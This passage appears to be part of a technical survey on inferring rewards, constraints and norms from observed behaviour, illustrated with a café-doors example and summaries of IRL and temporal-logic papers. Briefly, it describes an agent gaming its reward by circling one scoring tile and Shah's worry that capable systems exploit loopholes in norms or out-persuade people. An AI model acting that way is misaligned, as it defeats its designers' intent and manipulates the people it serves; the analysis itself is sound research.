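A noisily rational agent with this reward (taking α = 1) follows the policy π. The function v adds v(s) to the reward for the current state and subtracts the expected value of v(s′) for the next state. These terms don't change the agent's choices, so v can't be inferred from its behaviour. A learner can ignore v as long as actions keep leading to the same places. In a building where they lead elsewhere, the added and subtracted terms may no longer cancel out, and the learned reward may favour actions the demonstrator would never take.

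Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the order of preferences. They add that a learner can resolve much of the rest if it sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

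A second layout is enough to show how this works in the café. Suppose the detour to the far door grows from 4 steps to 6, and now only 15 of 20 customers take it. Let c be the cost of a step, which the learner no longer assumes it knows. The two layouts give

α(w − 4c) = ln 19 and α(w − 6c) = ln 3.

Subtracting one from the other gives αc ≈ 0.92, so w ≈ 7.2c. The learner can now infer that customers will accept a detour of about 7 steps for the far door, without assuming a value for α or c. It still cannot separate α from the scale of the rewards, but it doesn't need to do so just to predict which door is worth the walk.

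If 19 out of 20 still used the far door with the longer detour, the subtraction would give αc = 0, which in the model means that customers do not mind walking at all. A person who saw them take the shortest way everywhere else would suspect a rule or a habit instead. Whether customers respond to a longer detour is therefore useful evidence, but a learner can only use it if rules are among the explanations it considers.

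### Telling wants from mistakes

All these calculations depend on the customers being roughly good at getting what they want. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that some assumption like this is unavoidable, because a learner can't infer rewards from policies without a model of how the two are related.

Mindermann and Armstrong examine what happens without it. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R). They give three pairs that fit any policy whatever:

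- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for each of those actions, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The customers in the café could be acting out of habit, enjoying every step of their usual route, or hating every step and reliably choosing the worst option. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the policy perfectly. Whatever the learner then does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the data is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

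Mindermann and Armstrong find that preferring simpler pairs does not rule out the strange ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and the strange pairs are among the simplest because anyone who has the policy needs only a few more lines of code to write them down. A realistic account of human wants and biases contains more information than the policy does, so it takes a longer program. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the realistic pair gives another of about the same complexity, but with exactly opposite wants. They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic pair is very short.

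The proof shows that the missing assumptions must come from somewhere other than behaviour, but not that they are hard to find. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and Mindermann and Armstrong take this as a sign that humans share the kind of assumptions needed. For example, nobody assumes that café customers choose the door they hate most. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferred them together with the person's preferences.

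A more ordinary danger is that people repeat the same mistake, while the model treats mistakes as random. Suppose 18 of the 20 customers never noticed the near door, and the other two used one door each. Only those two chose between the doors, and their even split implies that w is 4. A learner that assumes all 20 knew about both doors will infer 6.9. Observing more customers will not shrink the error, because they will overlook the near door too.

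### Whose coffee is it?

Even if the learner infers the reward perfectly, it still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a household robot watches someone make coffee every morning and correctly infers that the person values drinking it. If the robot adopts this reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Similarly, a delivery robot that adopts the customers' liking for the garden will carry its parcel 4 extra steps to get a view that is of no use to it.

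Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by treating the situation as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what happens to the person, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the person wants and helping them get it. If the person wants coffee, the robot makes it and leaves it for the person to drink.

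The person's best behaviour changes as well, because their actions now also inform the robot. For example, suppose a café owner values each coffee at v and each tea at 1 − v. The owner makes two drinks while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 20 coffees, 20 teas or 12 of each. If v is 0.52, an owner working alone would make two coffees. The robot might reasonably conclude that the owner prefers coffee and make 20 more, for a total value of 22 × 0.52 = 11.44. If the owner instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it will make 12 of each and the total will rise to 13. The owner gives up 0.04 on the first two drinks to get a better batch from the robot.

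The robot can infer correctly only if it knows whether the owner is teaching. A robot that expects a lesson will infer too much from two coffees made by someone who was thirsty. Customers leaving a café are not teaching anyone, so a robot watching them cannot rely on their choices being informative.

In cooperative IRL, the robot also has no goal apart from the person's. The newcomer has its own parcel to deliver and needs to know which routes the customers would object to. A reward function inferred from the customers combines these objections with what they like for themselves. One way to separate the two is constraint inference, which assumes that the goal is known and infers only the limits on pursuing it.

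### Norms as rewards

Some researchers have nevertheless used IRL to learn norms by giving each norm a reward function. A robot might need to keep out of an occupied bathroom but not an occupied kitchen. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, separate the situation s, which concerns the robot's task, from the context c, which determines which norms apply and which the robot cannot influence. An activation function then gives each norm a weight between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, the robot maximises the weighted sum

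Σ_k φ_k(s, c) R_k(s),

where R₀ is the reward for the task itself and the other R_k belong to the norms. The learner infers the rewards and the activation function together from demonstrations that comply with the norms.

The separation mainly saves computation. If each of five guests either wants a drink or doesn't, there are 32 possible contexts. Including the context in the description of the situation multiplies the computation needed for each planning step by 32², or 1,024. With separate rewards, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of norms.

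Guo, Wang and colleagues tested this in two simulations with 500 demonstrations each. In one, a robot waiter on its way to the kitchen had to visit guests who wanted a drink and avoid the others. In the other, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to go to a supply point if the runner stopped there, but keep away if the runner was only passing. With a single supply point, all four IRL methods tested learned to help the runner. Maximum entropy IRL and one other standard method never learned when to keep away, but the new method did. With five supply points, the new method also did better than Bayesian IRL.

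These results show that IRL can learn when to apply a rule once researchers have specified the norms and chosen the context features. The demonstrations came from simulated experts. Each norm is still a reward, so the robot can trade it against speed, and would drive through the supply point if that saved enough time.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (*Culturally-attuned AI*, 2025) used human behaviour instead. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant earned points by delivering onion soups within 60 seconds. Another cook, who was really a computer program, had to walk much further for onions and called for help. The participant could put an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups.

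In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so sharing varied more within each group than between them. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants but 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Men shared more than women, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics.

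Oliveira and colleagues then applied a version of maximum entropy IRL to 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. The reward function was a small neural network with 18 hand-picked inputs. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 in the model trained on Latino participants and 0.08 in the model trained on White participants. In six new kitchen layouts, the reward for sharing, relative to cooking, was still higher in the model trained on Latino participants.

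The researchers also applied these weights to a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income can give money to a poorer one. The agent with the weight of 0.27 donated more often than the one with 0.08. But the researchers had decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource", and a higher reward for that outcome leads to more giving. They did not test whether Latino participants would donate more than White participants, though they say such a test would be informative. They also mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

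Their method recovers a difference in average behaviour in a form people can inspect, but it is less clear whether the difference is one of norms. A weight of 0.27 measures how much an average member of the group values sharing, but not whether anyone in the group would think it wrong to refuse. The same average could come from a few people who feel obliged to share and many who never consider it.

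Another part of the experiment suggests that participants' sharing depended on more than a fixed preference for it. In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, where a randomly chosen half had a partner who gave them onions. Back in the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as much as they had in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. The reward functions were trained only on the first round, and none of their 18 inputs records whether a participant has been helped, so they predict the same amount of sharing from both groups.

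## Learning what is forbidden while keeping one's own goal

Constraint inference, which much of the literature calls inverse constrained reinforcement learning, assumes that the observed agents' goal is known. If the agents pass up a better way of reaching that goal, this is evidence of a constraint, a limit on the actions they can take or the situations they can enter. A learner that has inferred the constraints can then pursue a different goal within them.

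Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generated routes that were more efficient than the recorded ones. If the demonstrators were trying to be efficient, each of these better routes must break a constraint somewhere, while every point on a recorded route must be permissible. In the café, the near door would save customers 4 steps, but they don't use it and they walk freely over the rest of the floor, so the door is probably forbidden.

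Many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, which is a technical reason for taking the goal as known (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical reason. The task is often easy to write down, as when a driver wants to arrive quickly, but the things a driver must not do on the way are mostly unwritten.

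### How a ban explains the longer walk

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the noisily rational model of Ziebart and colleagues and add a set of constraints C. The probability of a route ξ becomes

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) · 1_C(ξ) / Z(C),

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward under the known goal. The term 1_C(ξ) is 1 if the route complies with C and 0 if it does not, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that comply. Each added constraint removes routes from this sum, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the routes people would most probably have taken, without removing any that somebody did take.

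Suppose each step in the café has a reward of −1 and, for now, that all 20 customers used the far door. Without a ban, the probability of a far-door exit is exp(−7) / (exp(−3) + exp(−7)), or about 0.018. With a ban on the near door, it is 1. A single far-door exit is therefore about 56 times as likely with the ban as without it, and all 20 together are about 10³⁵ times as likely.

By this measure alone, the best explanation would ban everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed routes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the café also has a kitchen door 8 steps away, which no customer used. Once the near door is off limits, the model predicts that 27 per cent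 of customers will leave through the kitchen. Banning the kitchen door too would reduce the divergence by 0.31, well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, so the learner adds a second ban. If the kitchen door were 12 steps away, the model would predict that hardly anyone would use it. Banning it would then reduce the divergence by only 0.007, so the learner would stop without adding the ban.

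Choosing constraints one at a time may miss the best combination. However, two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best pair would, and longer lists always remove at least 63 per cent as much as the best list of the same length.

In a simulated grid with 100 recorded routes, the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so almost nobody would have made that move even if it were allowed. The method would miss a café's rule against climbing on the tables for the same reason. Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the volunteers' reward function from walks across the same floor when it was empty, then looked for constraints that explained the change in their routes. The method found the obstacle in the middle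 of the room, though it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three clear ones. A café with recordings from before a suspected rule came in could use the same approach.

### One customer who breaks the rule

In the actual record, the twentieth customer used the near door. Under a strict ban, that exit has a probability of zero, and so does the whole record. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. With one violator in the data, the learner has to assume there is no ban, even though the probability of 19 far-door exits out of 20 would then be about 1 in 10³².

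Soft constraints allow for occasional violations. Each forbidden step has a cost c, and the observed agents maximise their reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget α:

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ α.

A budget of zero makes this a strict ban. If leaving by the near door has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, customers are allowed to use that door on up to 1 visit in 20 on average, which fits the record. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* infers such constraints by adjusting the cost function until an agent trained under it behaves like the demonstrators. It applies the method to simulated robots and real highway driving.

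The budget describes how often customers break the rule, but the rule may allow no exceptions. A robot with the customers' costs and budget would use the near door on 1 delivery in 20, as a clone would. Its designer could instead keep the learned costs and set the robot's budget to zero.

### Learning constraints by trial

Scobee and Sastry's method considers every possible constraint separately, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 for permissible actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. They train an agent to maximise the known reward under the network's current constraints, compare its trajectories with the demonstrators', and update the network. The update follows the slope

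∇L ≈ average over demonstrations of ∇log ζ(τ) − average over the agent's trajectories of ∇log ζ(τ),

where ζ(τ) is the product of the network's outputs along trajectory τ. Steps that the demonstrators take become more permissible, and steps that only the agent takes become less so. An extra term pushes all the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.

In one test, an agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. The designers meant it to drive laps, but an agent trained on points alone drove back and forth over one tile. An agent that also used constraints learned from a demonstrator driving round the track performed as well as the demonstrator. Two simulated walking robots likewise learned to stay out of a forbidden area behind them, even though they could move backwards more easily than forwards.

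The agent discovers the constraints partly by breaking them in a simulator, which the newcomer cannot do among real customers. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only recordings of compliant behaviour. Their method first learns how actions change the situation, then generates variations on the recorded trajectories that would have earned more reward and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. It also looks for places where a small change would have increased the reward but the demonstrator did not make it, which suggests that the demonstrator was at the edge of what is allowed. In simulations, the method recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, even though those methods also had examples of possibly unsafe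 behaviour.

### Why learners forbid too much

Demonstrators avoid some places because of a rule and others because they have no reason to go there. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 routes from a simulated walker that liked grass with 10 from one that liked rocks, without labelling which walker took each route. Their method sorts the routes into groups, estimates a reward function for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. It correctly inferred that water was off limits to both walkers, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that neither walker had happened to cross.

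More varied goals can reduce this error. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They tested a learner on ten tasks in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. The learner knew the goal of each task but not where the walls were. From demonstrations of a single task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten sets of walls, each learned from a different task, also failed. When the learner used all ten tasks together to find one set of walls, it recovered roughly the true layout. In the café, customers who fetch a newspaper or look for a power socket similarly reveal more of the open floor than customers who are leaving.

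Ten tasks were enough to learn the constraint in one maze, but Kim and colleagues show that identifying a constraint exactly can take as many different demonstrator policies as there are pairs of situations and actions. A learner can manage with fewer if its future tasks resemble the ones it has watched. After watching enough tasks, it will then be, on average, almost as safe and successful as the demonstrators.

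The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not require knowing anyone's goal. If two policies each stay within a safety limit, so does any mixture of them, so the learner only uses mixtures of the demonstrated policies. This guarantees safety as long as the demonstrations were safe. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay old behaviour and may do very badly at a new task. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, balance safety and performance by scoring each action on both its expected reward and the apparent safety of the situation, so that the learner isn't limited to the most cautious choices.

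### Passing the constraints to a different agent

The newcomer differs from the customers in both its goal and its body. Anwar and colleagues tested both kinds of difference. They gave the constraints learned from the four-legged walking robot to a simple point-like robot whose task was to move in a circle, and to a copy of the walking robot with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as demonstrators that knew the true constraints.

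For comparison, they adapted GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy against a classifier, by giving it the task reward so that it had to learn only the constraints. This version matched their method on the original robots. On the two new robots it broke no constraints, but it received less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, because it had marked too many actions as forbidden. Success at the original task therefore did not reliably predict whether the constraints would transfer.

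The demonstrators' physical abilities can also affect which constraints a learner infers. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the situations in which failure has become inevitable, even if it has not happened yet. Suppose a one-way turnstile stands in front of the near door. Customers who may not use the door will also avoid the turnstile, because they could not get back. A robot that could roll back under the bar would break no rule by going through, but the learned constraint would keep it out. The error is more serious when the demonstrators are more agile than the learner, because a heavy robot that watched them stop just short of a forbidden area may be unable to stop there.

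### Is a ban just a large penalty?

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, maximising a reward within constraints is equivalent to maximising a modified reward without them. The modified reward subtracts each constraint's cost, multiplied by a number just large enough to keep the agent within the limit. In the café, a noisily rational customer who may use the near door on 1 visit in 20 needs a multiplier of 4 + ln 19, or about 6.9. From the same record, IRL inferred a liking for the far door worth the same 6.9 steps.

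In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) question whether the multiplier needs to be computed separately. Constraint inference normally runs three nested searches, for the costs, the multiplier and the policy. If the learner can choose costs of any size, it can absorb the multiplier into them and search only for the costs and the policy. The problem is then ordinary IRL with a known task reward.

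Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robot tasks. Plain IRL broke the constraints in fewer episodes than the standard constraint method on most measures, and earned about as much reward or more before the first violation. A version with a few technical improvements earned clearly more. They also tried recordings in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of one robot's trajectories contained violations. Both the improved version and the standard constraint method kept the learner's violations near zero, so a single rule-breaker need not make a neural learner fail, as it does Scobee and Sastry's learner. Results varied considerably between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the agent, so they do not conclude that IRL is always better.

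Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning a penalty instead of a ban can fail when the environment changes. In their example, a route through a forbidden place earns 2 and a safe route earns 1. A penalty of 1.2 explains why the demonstrator took the safe route, since it reduces the forbidden route's value to 0.8. In a new environment, the forbidden route earns 2.2 and the safe one 0.8. After the same penalty, the forbidden route is worth 1, so the learner takes it, whereas a learner that had inferred a ban would still avoid it.

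They tested this in four grid worlds, raising the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the chance of a random move. The agents with learned penalties entered forbidden squares in the new versions, while those with learned constraints stopped doing so as training went on. The theoretical limit on the number of samples needed is higher for constraints than for penalties by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. The safety guarantee holds only for strict bans and only where the forbidden areas of the two environments overlap. Soft constraints lack this guarantee, though they still hold up better than penalties when the reward changes.

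The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the two papers carry different things over to the new task. In Yue and colleagues' example, the learner keeps a penalty of fixed size. Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned costs as a constraint and calculating a new multiplier for them. If the café's detour grows from 4 steps to 10, a fixed penalty of 6.9 predicts that over 95 per cent of customers will use the near door. A constraint with a budget of 0.05 still predicts 5 per cent, because the multiplier rises to 12.9. So a ban and a penalty describe behaviour equally well in one unchanging café, but their predictions differ when breaking the rule becomes more tempting.

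The learner can't tell from either version whether a rule exists. The factor of 10³⁵ in favour of a ban came from comparing it with a single alternative, that customers care only about steps. If they instead like the garden enough to walk 12 extra steps for it, the probability that all 20 exits are by the far door is 99.3 per cent without a ban, and adding one raises that probability by less than 1 per cent. Anything the assumed goal leaves out, such as a liking, a habit or a locked door, can look like a constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) relaxes the assumption of a known goal by inferring the task reward as well, and treats what the task does not account for as the constraint. The learner must then decide from behaviour alone which part of the reward belongs to the task.

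### A given task with learned norms

The methods above all learn prohibitions. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) combined a given task with something closer to a duty. In a simulated burning warehouse, a robot earned reward for time spent on a particular tile, which represented a job such as calling the fire brigade. The robot could also rescue lost workers wandering the building by reaching them within 100 steps, but its task reward did not count rescues. It was given 10 human demonstrations, in which people mostly went to the workers and ignored the tile.

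From the demonstrations, the robot learned a score f(s, a) by a method similar to GAIL. It then maximised

E[Σ λ(f(s, a) − log π(a | s)) + (1 − λ) r₀(s, a)],

where r₀ is the reward for the task and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the norms. The term −log π(a | s) rewards the policy for staying varied. With λ at 0.1, the robot rescued workers and still spent time on its tile. The demonstrators never had to show how to do the robot's own job, which is the main attraction of the approach for a learner like the newcomer.

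But the demonstrators only followed the norm, whereas café customers follow norms while going about their own business, so a score learned from the customers would include their liking for the garden. The norm in the warehouse is also a weighted reward, so a valuable enough task could outweigh a rescue, and the designer has to choose λ. Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent and left conflicting norms to later work.

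### Norms as an easier target than values

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that learning norms might be enough to keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe, even if nobody had worked out what humans ultimately value. He divided the problem into learning what to do, where he argued ordinary AI research will keep making progress, and learning what not to do, where failure leads to catastrophe. If systems reliably followed human norms, people could stay in charge of the overall direction and use the systems as tools to make better decisions and invent better technology.

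Rohin Shah claimed that norms are easier to learn than a full account of human values. People find it hard to say what their values are, but children learn norms such as not littering and not taking other people's things. Researchers can also name many norms, which makes it easier to check whether a system follows them. A group has already settled on its norms, so a learner does not have to combine its members' conflicting values. Human agreements also rely on norms, so someone who hires a cleaner doesn't need to write into the contract that the vases must not be broken. Shah did not claim that learning norms is easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems that accept correction.

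Rohin Shah also warned that a capable system with its own goal will probably find the nearest strategy that the norms do not forbid. A robot that may not carry a parcel through the near door might pass the parcel through the window beside it. Constraint inference doesn't determine how cautious the learner should be. A learner that bans as little as the evidence requires will allow the window, while one that bans everything it has never seen will get stuck as soon as somebody moves a chair into the usual path. Shah thought such workarounds very likely if the norms were fixed in advance, but perhaps manageable if the norms changed as fast as the world did. The café could ban using the window too, but it would probably do so only after the robot had passed a parcel through it.

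Norms change and differ between groups, so a learner has to notice the changes and know which group's norms apply. One critic argued that the learner needs a model of the boundaries between groups before it can learn any norms, and Rohin Shah agreed that a learner has to deal with this variation. Written laws are a useful starting point, but a machine that reads them literally will make mistakes. For example, a rule against entering a home uninvited should not keep a rescue robot out of a burning flat.

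Human norms also depend on the limits of human ability. People are free to say what they like and are encouraged to be interesting, which does little harm when the best anyone can do is hold a good conversation. A system with far greater skill could follow the same norm and write messages that people could not resist. Rohin Shah treated this as another case where technology requires norms to change quickly. This reply is less convincing here than for the parcel, because the people who would have to change the norm are the ones reading the messages.

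The last difficulty, which Rohin Shah also raised, is technical. Many policies can satisfy a norm, so an algorithm has no single best one to search for. Constrained reinforcement learning partly solves this by having the learner maximise its own reward among the policies that comply, but the norm must be a function it can compute from a description of the situation. Anwar and colleagues' network, for example, evaluates each step separately, so it could not learn a norm that depends on earlier steps if its input were only positions. It can also be hard to say which action breaks a norm, as when a robot stops in a doorway and blocks people's way out by doing nothing.

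## Writing observed norms as explicit rules, and testing them against inverse reinforcement learning

A learner that scores each step by position cannot represent a history-dependent norm, such as the café rule that customers must leave through the door they entered. A learner can instead write candidate rules as statements about the whole visit and look for the one that best fits what the customers did. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) call this norm inference in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. Given a logical language and recorded trajectories, the learner searches for a statement that the observed agents could have been trying to satisfy.

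### Rules about time

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "not", "and", "or" and "if". Its basic parts are propositions, facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the customer is at the near door". If φ and ψ are statements, then:

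- Xφ means that φ is true at the next step.
- Gφ means that φ is true now and at every later step.
- Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ will be true at some point, and φ is true until then.

A ban on the near door is G ¬near, which means that the customer is never at the near door. For a single visit, the rule about leaving by the door one came in by is

G(in_near → G ¬out_far) ∧ G(in_far → G ¬out_near).

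In words, a customer who comes in by one door, near or far, never goes out by the other. Kasenberg (2018) points out in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that LTL has no operator for "ought". A formula only divides histories into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so the same formula could describe a duty, a habit or a locked door.

To check a formula step by step, a computer translates it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as propositions become true or false. Four states are enough for the rule about doors: the customer has not come in yet, came in by the near door, came in by the far door, or has broken the rule. The planner then pairs every position on the floor with every state of the automaton, so "at the counter" becomes several situations, such as "at the counter, having come in by the near door". Each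 pair includes everything about the past that the rule depends on, so ordinary planning methods work again. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses the same construction to train agents on rules their designers supply.

### Scoring a rule against random behaviour

People sometimes break rules, so the learner needs a measure of how badly a trajectory violates a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz count the steps that one would have to delete to make the rest of the trajectory comply:

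Viol_φ(τ) = min_N Σ_{t∈N} γ^t.

Here N can be any set of steps whose removal leaves a trajectory that satisfies φ, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a customer who is at the near door on step 3 has a violation cost of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The measure assumes long violations are worse than short ones, so standing in a doorway for ten steps counts as worse than throwing one punch. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that real moral norms probably do not work this way.

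A low violation cost is not enough to recommend a rule, because everyone satisfies a statement that is always true. The learner therefore subtracts the cost of behaving at random:

Obj(φ) = Viol_φ(observed) − Viol_φ(random).

The best rules have very negative scores. Suppose the café's doors are at opposite ends of a corridor, with the counter 3 steps from one and 7 from the other. A customer who took every step at random would leave by the near door 70 per cent of the time. If we ignore discounting, the average penalty for breaking the ban on the near door is 0.7 for this random customer and 0.05 for the actual customers, so the ban's score is 0.05 − 0.7 = −0.65. The one customer who broke the rule hardly affects the score, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method, which infers strict bans, can't infer a ban that has been broken even once.

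However, "always be outside", or G outside, scores much better than the ban. The actual customers spend an average of 6.8 steps inside and the random customer spends 21, which gives a score of −14.2. This formula is also one symbol shorter, so a learner that prefers short rules with good scores would keep it and discard the ban. Because the score compares the customers with aimless behaviour, any purpose they have can look like a rule. Constraint inference avoids this by comparing them with people who pursue a known goal.

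### Searching for short rules

Kasenberg and Scheutz search for formulas that are simple and explain the behaviour well, measuring complexity by the number of symbols in a formula. Their genetic search starts with 100 formulas, recombines and alters them for 50 generations, and favours the ones that do well on both measures. They keep each formula for which the search has found no alternative that is both simpler and better at explaining the behaviour.

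One method scored the observed behaviour by the situations the demonstrator reached, and another scored it by the actions the demonstrator chose. In one test, a demonstrator kept trying to bring about a good situation, but each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success. The right rule was "always be in the good situation". Scoring by situations found this rule in 2 of 20 runs, and most runs returned only a formula that is always false. Scoring by actions found the right rule in all 20 runs, because it took account of what the demonstrator was trying to do.

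Scoring by actions has its own drawback in the café. It treats all the actions that anyone took in a situation as equally likely, so the 19 customers who headed for the far door and the one who headed for the near door count as an even split. This shrinks the ban's score from −0.65 to −0.2.

In the other test, a robot vacuum cleaner with a small battery was supposed to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. All 20 runs of the search instead returned "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean at some later point". These formulas are simpler than the real rule and lead to the same behaviour in that room. The behaviour would differ if somebody else could do the cleaning, since only the real rule requires the robot to vacuum. As with "always be outside" in the café, the learner recovered something closer to a goal than a norm.

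This test had only 77 situations, but scoring by actions took about 9 hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could represent the aims in both tests, and that IRL would probably find it faster. They offer the tests as evidence that norm inference can work at all.

Later researchers have improved the search and relaxed some of its assumptions, though *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes that learning temporal logic remains computationally hard. That paper looks for a formula that separates good examples from bad ones, but a newcomer to the café has no examples of bad visits. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) allows for mistakes in the recordings by requiring only that each recording could satisfy the rule with at most a few changes. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic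 Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) infers rules about probabilities, such as how likely an agent is to reach a place eventually, and uses them to describe how policies trained by reinforcement learning differ.

### The consent test

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared norm inference with IRL on a task where the right action depends on earlier events. A robot looks after a sick person, who sometimes signals consent to care and sometimes withdraws it. The robot should give care if and only if the latest signal was consent. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1, but never does both. The robot's description of the situation includes whether it gave care at the previous step, whether the person has just given consent, and whether they have just withdrawn it.

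In each trial, a planner that knew the rule produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and the researchers tested the policy that maximised this reward. Over 500 trials, the policy chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that IRL fails because the right action depends on the latest signal, which the description includes only at the moment it arrives.

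This explanation does not quite fit the task. The description includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so a robot that has behaved correctly so far can repeat its last action until a new signal arrives. This policy depends only on the present situation, so a behavioural clone that takes the most common action in each of the six possible situations should be able to learn it from the same demonstrations.

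IRL seems to have failed for a narrower reason. The researchers gave it one feature for each situation, so the inferred reward depended only on which situation the robot was in. The robot's action determines whether it will have given care by the next step, but doesn't affect the next signal. Any reward of this kind therefore favours the same action in every situation or favours neither action. Always giving care, never giving it and choosing at random are all wrong about half the time, which fits the results. A reward that depended on both the situation and the action could have produced the right behaviour.

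Using the last action as a reminder is fragile, though. After a single mistake, the robot would repeat it until the next signal, while an automaton that tracked the signals would correct it at once. In other tasks, the description contains no reminder at all. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives a clearer example, which amounts to walking back and forth between two rooms through a hallway. The norms require the agent to continue to the opposite room each time, so the right direction in the hallway depends on which room it has just left. If the description includes only the present place, no policy can choose correctly more than half the time in the long run, so no reward function on those places can produce the required behaviour. The café's rule about doors poses the same problem.

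Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task. They say it could find the rule in principle, but the search would take a long time. The rule they wrote has 15 symbols, while the longest formulas reported in the 2017 tests had 5, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. The test therefore shows that one form of IRL failed, but not that norm inference would have succeeded.

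### Rules inferred from agents that have none

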